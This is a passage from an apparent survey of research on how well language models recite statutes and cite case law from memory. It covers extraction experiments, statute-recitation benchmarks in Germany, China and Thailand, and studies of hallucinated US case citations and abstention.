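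The recovered copies also contained errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output contained 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*, but it also repeated long passages. When a model stopped reproducing a book's text, it often kept writing with the correct characters and plot elements. GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* has the correct characters and forest setting, but no matching passage long enough to count as extraction. Smaller changes are even harder to notice. In *The Catcher in the Rye*, an old man can get "a big bang" out of buying a blanket, but Grok 3 changed this to a "kick". A change that small could matter in a statute.

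### When a near match counts as success

Researchers who study copyright or privacy reasonably count near matches as extraction, since a book with a few altered commas is still a copy of the book. In an authoritative record, the same changes are errors. A model with a high rate of near-verbatim extraction may therefore have a much lower rate of exact recall.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured both exact and near-verbatim extraction in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if at most five edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one token, would turn it into the original. They could extract at least 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages in the training text of OLMo 2 32B, which is public, by this looser standard and at least 1.42% exactly.

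For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, researchers calculated how likely Llama 1 13B was to produce different versions of the text. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%. A slightly wrong version, which the model generates when it always takes the most probable token, had 14.8%. All the close versions together had at least 71.6%, so when the model produces a close version of the passage, it is exactly right at most one time in five. Always taking the most probable token would make the output repeatable, but the user would then get the same wrong version every time.

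The researchers found 1,289 passages of the novel that the larger Llama 2 70B could approximate but never reproduce exactly under their sampling settings. Many of the differences were as small as a space beside a dash. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book. Statutes also exist in several editions, which often differ because of amendments.

### Separating memory from prediction

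A model can also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) account for this by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. This comparison is necessary because a high success rate alone doesn't show that the model memorized the text. In an extreme case, when they asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage that was in the prompt, it succeeded on 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the passages it had never seen.

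A realistic test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training text of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. Given a 50-token prefix, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. Prediction alone would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions, although the comparison cannot identify which ones. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the model had probably seen the text of the single match behind the second figure.

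The method also works with probabilities. Each of N unseen passages W gets a score, such as the probability of its exact continuation. The researchers then compare the score of a candidate passage s with these:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}|}{N + 1}$$

A small value means that almost no unseen passage scored as high as the candidate, so prediction is a poor explanation for the candidate's score. If the researchers accept only values up to 0.1%, they will wrongly call an unseen passage memorized at most about one time in a thousand. Continuations of 10 tokens produced far more matches than continuations of 50 tokens, but at that threshold, after subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers found memorization in only 1.06% of the training passages with 10-token continuations, compared with 2.64% with 50-token ones.

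*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claims that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the paper counted matches that were too short, risked leaking the target text in its prompts, and had no controls. Cooper also co-wrote all the book studies above, so most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

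Matched comparisons can also reveal memorization that ordinary sampling would never find. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired older books with recent ones by the same authors and used the recent book to set the probability above which a passage in the older one counted as memorized. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that someone could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Beam search can reach some improbable passages with less computation, but much of what the weights hold is useless to a person who wants to read it. A passage that misses the threshold may also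 still be in the weights, in a form that this prompt does not bring out.

### From novels to statutes and judgments

Someone looking up a law normally has a citation or a question, not the opening words. A 50-token prefix would cover more than half of Minnesota's 58-word section on authentication, and a reader who already has that much of the official text has little need for the model. Continuing a passage from its beginning is also a different task from finding it by its number.

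The book results also don't show whether a model would recite a typical statute better or worse than a typical novel. Official sites, commercial publishers and court opinions reproduce important provisions, and that repetition should make them easier to recite. But successive versions of a section often begin with the same words, so one prefix can have several genuine continuations, only one of which is in force. An extraction experiment compares the output with the copy the researcher chose, so if that copy were a repealed version, a perfect match would still count as a success.

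Legal drafting also makes memorization harder to detect. The natural control for an old statute is one enacted after the model was trained, but legislatures reuse so much wording that a model could predict much of the new text anyway. Whether correct text came from memory or prediction doesn't matter to a user, but it matters to a researcher because success on standard clauses is weak evidence that the model will get the unusual clause right. Judgments probably vary even more, with a few famous paragraphs that later courts quote constantly and long stretches that nobody quotes.

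To show that a model reliably recalls a whole collection, a test would have to draw documents at random from the official source. The prompt would contain only what a user has, such as a citation and a date. The model would get one attempt at ordinary settings, and the tester would compare the complete output with the official text for that date. The tester would then report the share of documents the model reproduced entirely correctly and how often it declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

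The sample would also have to be large. If the model recites 300 randomly chosen sections perfectly, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In a code of 20,000 sections, that still allows for nearly 200 faulty ones, and nothing in the output would show which they are. Showing that fewer than one section in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 perfect recitations. That is more than the number of sections in the code, so the tester might as well check every section against the official text.

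## Tests of reciting statutes from memory

Some tests give a model the number of a statute section and ask for the text, which a program then compares with the official wording. This is more realistic than asking the model to continue a passage. Others supply the text and ask for the number. A large Thai benchmark checks whether the sections that models cite from memory exist. Results range from nearly complete recitation to almost none, depending on the model and how famous the provision is.

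### Scoring a recitation

Many recitations are partly right, so researchers usually give partial credit. The most common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If the official text has m words, the model's answer has n words, and the shared series has L words, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{m} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{n} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

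Suppose a statute reads: "A person who holds a permit may appeal within 30 days if the authority gave no reasons and held no hearing." A model recites it but writes "or" instead of "and". Twenty of the 21 words match, so the model scores about 95%. But a permit holder who received reasons and no hearing can appeal under the model's version but not under the real one.

Now suppose another model answers, "If the authority gave no reasons and held no hearing, a permit holder may appeal within 30 days." This is legally correct, but it reverses the order of the two halves. The longest shared series is the ten words from "if" to "hearing", so the score is 20/39, or 51. ROUGE-L is a reasonable way to rank models by how much wording they have memorized, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to rely on a particular recitation.

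### German provisions that everyone cites

*GPBam* has the most recent results of this kind. It prompts models with "What is the exact wording of VwGO § 154?", changing the provision each time (VwGO is Germany's code of administrative court procedure). The instructions ask for the current version without warnings or follow-up questions, or for the most detailed summary possible if the model can't recite the provision. They don't allow the model to abstain, and a model that correctly identifies a provision it can't recite and gives a fair summary can score the same as one that botches the recitation.

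The researchers chose two sets of 100 provisions. The first contains the provisions that appear most often in the reference solutions to the benchmark's exam cases. The second contains those cited in the most German court decisions, according to an open citation database. The official copy of federal law they used has 106,354 provisions, so the test covers at most 0.2% of them, and these are the most famous ones. Repetition in training text produces exact recall, so this selection favors the models about as much as any selection could.

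The table gives ROUGE-L scores for nine of the 32 models, along with their scores on the exam essays.

| Model | Set 1: exam solutions | Set 2: court decisions | Essay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.7 | 34.4 | 41.5 |
| Soofi-S-Isar | 26.2 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
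| Gemma 4 31B | 18.5 | 14.3 | 32.9 |
| SteuerLLM | 14.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

Claude Opus 5's 90.0 on the second set is impressive for a model working from memory, but it is an average. Like an average error rate per token, it does not show how many provisions are entirely correct. Some of the missing points may also come from harmless additions, such as the section's heading, which lower precision.

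Gemini 3.7 Flash matched Claude on the first set but scored 20 points lower on the second, so the result depends on which provisions are tested, even when all of them are famous. Scores fall quickly below these two models, and 24 of the 32 models scored under 30 on the first set. The lowest scores, between 7 and 10, may reflect little more than the common words any two German provisions share.

Size explains only part of the difference in scores. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, recites better than any other open-weight model in the test, although its general capability is modest. An older DeepSeek model with 685 billion parameters scored only 25.0 on the first set. This fits the extraction experiments, in which models of similar size had memorized very different amounts of the same book.

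Only Claude Opus 5 ran inside an agent program, which added its own instructions. The researchers checked the transcripts and found that the model had read nothing except the prompt. *GPBam* does not include the strongest models of late 2026, so its top scores are probably not the best now possible.

### All of China's national statutes

A test of famous provisions can't show how well a model knows the rest of the law. *CLaw* is broader, covering all 306 of China's national statutes. Including older versions, its corpus has 424 texts, each dated. The researchers divided these into 64,849 entries, splitting articles into paragraphs and subparagraphs because Chinese judges cite the law at that level.

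In one of the test's two tasks, the model receives the name of a law, its date and an article number, and must produce the text. In the other, it receives the text and the year, and must identify the article, paragraph and subparagraph. Scoring is cumulative, so a model gets credit for the paragraph only if it also gets the article right.

ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro identified the right article most often, 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 56%, and Qwen2.5-Max was fourth with only 24.1%. The ten models' average accuracy was about a third as high for paragraphs as for articles. A likely reason is that Chinese statutes number their articles but not the paragraphs within them, so a model can learn an article's number from the words next to the text but has to count to find a particular paragraph.

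A model may answer some questions correctly without remembering the article number. One sample question quotes a passage that begins "This law is enacted to strengthen the ecological protection of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau". Statements of purpose nearly always come first in a Chinese statute, so a model can guess Article 1 without having seen this law. Few provisions in the middle of a statute offer such a clue.

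The models were no better at recitation. Doubao-1.5-Pro led here too, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.555 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and its answers needed an average of about 48 single-character edits to match the official text. GPT-4o produced almost none of the official wording, scoring 0.018 on BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, against Doubao's 0.451. The gap was much smaller on BERTScore, which compares meaning, at 0.592 against 0.808. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o can often paraphrase the gist of an article it can't quote. That is plausible, but BERTScore tends to give unrelated texts a fairly high score too, so 0.592 is weak evidence that GPT-4o knows the rule.

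Finding a provision and quoting it were partly separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly five percentage points better than Doubao-1.5-Pro at identifying the paragraph, but ranked fourth at reciting the text. A model that cites the right subparagraph may therefore still misquote it.

The four Chinese models ranked highest at identifying articles. Western models of the time had presumably seen Chinese statutes less often, and the researchers suggest that repetition in training matters more here than size. OpenAI's o1 came last partly because it often declined to answer, which counts as a failure. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably score higher, but these figures remain a useful warning about older and cheaper models, which many products still use.

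### How recitations go wrong

*CLaw* ranks DeepSeek-R1 as the best model overall and includes worked examples of its errors. The paper does not count how often each kind occurs, but the errors differ a great deal in how easily a reader would notice them.

The model often recites more than the article requested. When asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which forbids pedestrians to climb over barriers or force vehicles to stop, it recited all of Article 62, on crossing the road, and then Article 63. Every word was genuine, but nothing marked where Article 62 ended and Article 63 began. Similarly, it recited Article 45 of the Advertising Law correctly but then added fines from Article 64, so a reader would conclude that Article 45 contains its own penalty.

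Other additions are inaccurate. After correctly reciting Article 172 of the 2012 Criminal Procedure Law, on when prosecutors bring charges, the model added a garbled version of text from Article 234 about seized property. Article 234 says the property goes to the state treasury, but the model wrote that it goes to the court. Because the answer begins with several lines of correct text, a reader who checks only the opening would probably accept the rest.

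Small substitutions are harder to notice. Under China's Patent Law, an inventor who wants to file abroad must first undergo a confidentiality review, and the State Council (the cabinet) sets the "procedures, time limits" and other details of the review. DeepSeek-R1's output replaced this wording with "specific measures", which drops the reference to time limits.

In the worst case, the model made up an entire article. Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China. The model instead produced a rule requiring anyone stranded in the country by a natural disaster, equipment failure or traffic accident to report to the police. The rule is odd, and the mention of equipment failure might make a lawyer suspicious, but it has the tone and structure of a real provision.

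The model also mismatched paragraph numbers and text. When the researchers requested the second paragraph of Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law, it returned the second and third. It returned the fourth paragraph both when they requested the third and when they requested the fourth. Someone who made only one request would have had no reason to suspect an error.

Quoting the wrong version of a law is perhaps the most dangerous of these errors. The researchers asked for the third paragraph of Article 43 of the Civil Procedure Law as it stood in June 2017, which makes judges liable for taking bribes and bending the law. The model answered with a rule on challenging a decision about whether a judge must step aside, which the researchers trace to an earlier version of the law. Unlike invented text, outdated text appears in official sources, so a user who searches for it will find a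 match and the quotation will seem correct.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to answer. It declined to recite a law from April 2024, citing a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, even though the law predates that cutoff. For a law from December 2023, it gave a conflicting cutoff of October 2023. It also directed the user to official databases, which was good advice given the other errors on this list.

### Whether reciting goes with legal skill

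The German researchers compared each model's recitation with the quality of its exam essays, which it also wrote without any documents. Three other models graded each essay against a reference solution. The rank correlation between essay quality and recitation was 0.92 for the first set and 0.81 for the second, where 1 would mean that both tests put the 32 models in the same order.

This correlation does not prove that knowing the wording makes a model write better opinions. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, and a general capability index also correlates with the essay scores, at 0.85. Controlling for that index lowered the correlation between essay scores and recitation of the first set to 0.75, so general capability does not fully explain it. But a model trained on more German legal writing would have seen both the statutes and many examples of lawyers applying them, which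 alone could explain the rest. *GPBam* warns against a causal reading, and giving seven models the text of the relevant statutes raised their essay scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100.

Models that recite better do not always do better at other tasks. Soofi-S-Isar, a model from a German consortium, recites better than Gemma 4 31B but writes worse essays. *CLaw* found a similar mismatch in models' analyses of 254 cases selected by China's Supreme People's Court. Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best at reciting, ranked seventh of ten in reasoning about the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, though all four Chinese models were better at identifying articles.

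Even if the correlation is causal, it is of limited use to someone who needs the exact text, because it compares models and doesn't show whether a particular quotation is accurate. A good model may still misquote a statute in a well-argued opinion, and readers are less likely to check the quotation when the argument is good.

### Citing real sections, right sections and exact words

People usually describe a problem and rely on the model to select the relevant law; they rarely ask it to recite a statute. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tests this ordinary use with 1,670 problems drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts, in 17 areas of law from family disputes to public contracts. Each problem gives the facts and the date of the decision. The correct answer is the court's verdict and reasoning, and the sections of law it relied on, as they stood on that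 date.

The researchers ranked 33 models on 500 of these problems, which they keep secret so that no developer can train on them. In the closed-book part, the model receives only the problem and the date. Three other models grade the answer from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. Separately, a program checks every section the model cited against a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws. It counts a citation as invented if the law does not exist or has no such section. It leaves out citations that the database can't confirm or rule out, such as those to some ministerial regulations.

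The best models on this test almost never made up citations. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. If the citations were independent, zero in 6,157 would mean a true rate below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. They are not independent, because a model cites the same popular sections repeatedly, but the result is still very strong. The worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model with public weights, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

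However, a model can avoid inventing sections if it knows little more than the names of the laws and roughly how many sections each one has. The Thai Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,500 sections, numbered in order, so a model that picked a number below 1,500 at random would almost always name a real one. The errors fit this explanation, since 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the other 3,606 cited a section that a real law lacks. The theoretical result on memory also supports this explanation, because recognizing which items exist takes far less space than storing what they contain.

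Choosing the right section is harder. Suppose a court relied on four sections and a model cites six real ones, including three of the court's. The model's precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/4, which gives an F1 score of 0.60. In the closed-book test, the models of the large commercial providers had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60, so even the best of them missed some sections the court had used, cited others it had not, or both. F1 somewhat understates how good the citations are, because a court may leave out related law that a careful lawyer would mention.

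The Thai benchmark does not test whether a model can quote a section exactly. A model could cite the correct section every time but always misstate its wording, and neither the count of invented citations nor the F1 score would change. A correct section number also does not show that the model is using the right version, because an amendment can rewrite a section without changing its number.

The grades for whole answers are more encouraging. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory, which is in the range that Thai bar examiners call good, while the models with public weights scored between 0.95 and 3.92. However, Akarajaradwong and colleagues used Claude models to select the cases and extract the questions, and one of the three graders is also a Claude model, which could favor Anthropic's models in the grades. This is less of a concern for the invented citations, because they were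 identified by a database lookup.

### Training models on more law

If repetition produces recall, a developer could try to improve recall by training a model on more legal text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared nine models that had received extra training on Thai or legal text with related models that had not. Most scored about the same as the related models when answering from memory. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, trained on Thai legal text, scored 0.05 points out of 10 lower than the model it came from. Typhoon-S and Pathumma, two small Thai models, scored about half a point higher than their comparison model, but this comparison is less direct because the researchers could not run the model they were built from and used a sibling model instead.

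The rate of invented citations can be misleading on its own. SEA-LION v4.8 30B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, invented 24.4% of its citations, compared with 44.3% for the Nemotron model it came from, but its F1 score for citing the court's sections was still only 0.04. The extra training apparently made it more likely to name laws that exist, but it hardly ever named the ones that applied. In Z.ai's legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash, the share of invented citations also fell, from 14.9% to 11.1%, while the overall score from memory fell slightly.

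These comparisons concern citing statutes, but *GPBam* tested whether a few specialized models could recite them, with mixed results. SteuerLLM, a model adapted to German tax law, scored 14.0 and 17.2 on the two sets, much like general models of about its size. The test contains mainly administrative, constitutional, civil and procedural law, so this shows only that training on tax law did little for the rest of German law, and the model might still recite the tax code well. Soofi-S-Isar, whose developers deliberately increased the share of German in its training text, scored 26.2 on the first set, ahead of Gemma 4 31B at 18.5 and a Qwen model of similar size and design at 23.6. More German text may have helped, but these models differ in too many other ways to be sure, and a score of 26.2 is still far too low for usable recitation.

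None of these comparisons isolates the training that should help most, which is showing a model the exact text of every section many times, with its number and date attached. The experiments on invented biographies suggest that this could work. The Canadian benchmark adds weak evidence, since its fine-tuned model recalled somewhat more sections than a general model of the same size. But a developer would have to repeat some of the training whenever the legislature amended a section, and make sure that the new wording replaced the old. The training would also require the complete official text, which the developer could instead give the model to read.

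## Tests of citing case law from memory

In the United States and other common-law countries, court decisions are a source of law alongside statutes. A lawyer who relies on a decision has to identify it precisely, say where to find it and state what it decided. Language models have generally been worse at this than at citing statutes, but the size of the gap depends on the model, how well known the case is and what the tester counts as an error.

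### What a case citation contains

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks down the typical US citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and the relevant passage is on page 767. (A reporter is a set of books that publishes court opinions.) The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 1993. A lawyer would normally attach the citation to a sentence giving the holding, the legal rule the court applied to decide the case.

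| Part | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Aves v. Shah* | No such case exists, or the name belongs to a different one |
| Reporter citation | 997 F.2d 762 | The volume and page lead to another case, or to nothing |
| Pinpoint page | 767 | The case is right but the passage is elsewhere |
| Court and year | 10th Cir. 1993 | The reader misjudges whether the decision is binding or out of date |
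| Holding | In the lawyer's sentence | The court decided something narrower, or something else |

A model can get some of these right and others wrong because its training text often presents them apart. A textbook may explain a holding without giving the page, while a later opinion may list the full citation among ten others and say nothing about the holding. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is an opinion at that volume and page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

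### Why cases are harder to recall than statutes

The most direct comparison of how accurately models cite statutes and precedents is in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026). Three models wrote 189 answers to 21 essay questions, and a law graduate checked every statute and precedent they mentioned. A mention counted as a hallucination if the name or number was wrong, or if the quoted content contradicted the source. The models hallucinated 14.8% of their 2,575 mentions of statutes and 66.9% of their 441 mentions of precedents.

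This comparison slightly understates the hallucination rate for statutes, because a third of the answers came from prompts that included the relevant statutory text. But the published counts imply that the rate without that text was at most about 23%, so the gap remains large. A bigger concern is that OpenAI's o3 produced 539 of the 676 hallucinations, so the pooled figures may mostly describe o3. The other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are also old now. Japanese law rests mainly on codes, so the ratio may differ in countries where precedent matters more.

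Still, there are good reasons to expect a gap almost everywhere. There are far more decisions than statutes, and most decisions appear rarely in training text. A decision's volume and page numbers are also arbitrary, so a model that hasn't memorized them can't work them out.

A wrong guess at a case citation is also more likely to count as an invention than a wrong guess at a statute section. A guessed section number often belongs to a real section, which probably helped the models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested on Thai statutes. If a reporter volume has 1,500 pages and 150 opinions, a random page has a one in ten chance of being the first page of any opinion, and a one in 1,500 chance of being the first page of the right one. Because a case citation gives both a name and a page, a bad guess usually produces a mismatch that anyone with a database can detect. Part of the measured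 gap therefore reflects how much easier it is to catch a wrong case citation than a wrong section number, which often goes undetected.

### The first large test

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They asked fourteen kinds of question. The easy ones included whether a case existed, which court decided it and who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones required a quotation, the year a later court overruled the case, or the central holding.

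For nine of the fourteen questions, the researchers compared the answers with existing databases. For the other five, including the one about a case's central holding, they asked each model the same question twice and used GPT-4 to check the answers for contradictions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

On the questions with known answers, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did about as well as random guessing.

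All four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. This is unfortunate for people without lawyers, whose cases usually start in the lower courts. Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court decisions by prominence, using PageRank, a score based on which cases cite which. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones.

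These patterns fit the evidence that repeating material in training text leads models to recall it. But among the federal appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so influence does not explain all of the results.

The headline rates also depend on the prompt, which included three worked examples that affected how often the models declined to answer. When asked for a word-for-word quotation without examples, GPT-4 declined 69% of the time for Supreme Court cases and 99.9% for lower-court cases. With three sample quotations in the prompt, it declined only 15% of the time for the Supreme Court and 26% to 36% for the lower courts. Because Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as a non-hallucination, the examples raised the measured error rate. The examples did not change what case law GPT-4 had learned, but users would have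 received far fewer false quotations without them.

Models were also unreliable when asked whether a case exists. GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of made-up Supreme Court cases and 97% of made-up district court cases as real. GPT-4 accepted at most 7%, but the researchers attribute this low rate to a tendency to deny that any case exists, including real ones. A "no" from GPT-4 was therefore weak evidence that a case was fake.

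All four models are now obsolete, so the 58% to 88% range is weak evidence about current systems. The differences between courts and between famous and obscure cases are more likely to persist, because they result from what the training text contains.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer cases when they draft legal documents. They collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations and worked out 92 prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt is a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees. It includes facts about her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

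The researchers gave the same prompts to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. They did not count wrong pinpoint pages, false quotations or misstated holdings, so the results are a lower bound on citation errors.

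The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024, the rate had fallen to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

A document can contain many citations, so small differences in these rates matter. The experiment produced about 11 citations per document on average. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in 11 citations would be:

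| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% |

Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower these chances. But newer models put more citations in each document, which would raise the chances for GPT-5.1.

The rise since 2024 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it is measured against the best of the earlier releases, so it looks larger than it would against a typical one. The prompts are also a hard sample, since each came from a filing in which an AI tool had already failed.

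The rise may have occurred because newer models cite less famous cases, which are harder to remember. GPT-4o did cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5. Other documents had cited the median case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the median case from GPT-4o as few as 105 times. GPT-4o still made far fewer errors, so the raw error rates understate its improvement.

But this doesn't explain GPT-5.1 as well. A GPT-4o release had the lowest median, so by this measure GPT-5.1 was not citing more obscure cases than that release did. The measure is imperfect, because an invented case has no citation count and a median can hide a long tail of rare cases. GPT-5.1 also gave longer lists of citations, which may have gone beyond the cases it could recall reliably. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare error rates on equally well-known cases or ask each model for the same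 number of citations.

The experiment tested OpenAI's free default models, not its strongest ones, and a company picks its free default partly for cost. The results are good evidence about what a self-represented litigant with a free account would have received, but much weaker evidence about the limits of the technology, especially a year after GPT-5.1.

### Recovering the cases a court cited

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) report results in *LegalCiteBench* that look far worse. They built research questions from 1,000 recent US opinions and asked 21 models to name the cases each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. One of the questions concerns a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant.

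The test counts a real and relevant case as an error if the original court didn't cite it, so this score does not mean that 93% of its citations were fake. Two competent lawyers would give different lists, and courts cite many cases on procedural points outside the question. The benchmark's "misleading answer rate", between 89% and almost 100%, has a similar limitation because it is the share of low-scoring answers that name at least one case. It does show that the models nearly always gave an answer instead of declining to.

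Chen and colleagues also conclude that models check citations better than they produce them. This may well be true, but their evidence is weak. In one checking task, the sample prompt names the correct case, so a model can answer by reading carefully. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91 on this task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, which would be very strange if the task measured knowledge of case law.

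In another task, the model must identify a case from a description of its facts. Naming the wrong case still earns two points out of five, so a model that was always wrong could score 40 out of 100. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. The main exception was GPT-5-mini, with 74.

### When the right authority is missing

Sometimes no case supports what a lawyer wants to argue, and a good assistant should say so. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models do this, using the 5,314 excerpts from US opinions in the test set of CaseHOLD. Each excerpt cites a case but omits the court's short description of its holding, and the model has to pick the right description from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

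Most models still picked a holding when the correct one was absent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 38% of these items, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 86%. When the correct holding was present, each of the six text-generating models chose "none" less than 8% of the time.

Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no correct holding, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the items that had one. For most legal work, though, an unnecessary database search does much less harm than a false citation.

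Gemini alone gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of held-out items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent for unnecessary human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong holding is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence in its wrong picks averaged 91%. Instructions to abstain have mixed effects. When Chen and colleagues told three small models not to guess, Llama 3.1 8B declined 37% of the time and Mistral 7B less than 2%, and none of the three produced noticeably more correct citations.

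Demir's main test gives the model the excerpt, so it measures the model's willingness to decline more than its memory. A smaller test of 406 items comes closer to measuring recall. It showed only the citation and five possible holdings, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.7%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 50.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4%. The models may have inferred some answers from the case names, since a name like "State v. Smith" suggests a criminal case. But the best scores suggest that current models know the holdings of many cases, even fast, cheap models running with little reasoning.

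More reasoning may not make models better at abstaining. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason worsened their abstention by 24% on average. Lou and Shin focus mainly on people without a lawyer, who often leave out important facts or start from a mistaken idea of the law, and a model may build on the mistake. Dahl and colleagues had tested a version of this by asking models what a named justice argued in a dissent the justice never wrote, and the models often described the imaginary dissent.

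### Fewer invented cases or subtler errors

This evidence could mean that better models are solving the problem, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives that reading some support. The study tested models in conversations about 250 legal questions and required a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was false or did not support it. The hallucination rate was 77.3% for GPT-5-nano, 52.8% for GPT-5, 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 33.5% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on. Together with the fall from 25% to 1.23% in the drafting experiment, these results make it hard to argue that progress has stopped.

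Errors may instead be moving to rarer cases and subtler misstatements. The rates in *HalluHard* are several times higher than GPT-5.1's 6.57%, probably in part because they count citations to real sources that don't support the claim. However, the two tests used different questions. Fan and colleagues also relied on an automated judge that treats a source it cannot find as false, and many genuine court opinions are missing from free databases. They compared the automated judge with human reviewers only on questions about research papers, where the two agreed 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

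Subtle errors can also make up a larger share of a model's errors without becoming more common. Suppose a model invents 25 of every 100 cases and misstates the holdings of another 20, while its successor invents one and misstates ten. Misstatements have halved, but their share of the errors has risen from 44% to 91%. None of these studies tracks misstated holdings across generations of models on the same questions, so a shift from invented cases to subtler errors is plausible but unproven. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect the largest undetected problems to be real cases that don't support the point they are cited for, or that carry less authority than the answer implies.

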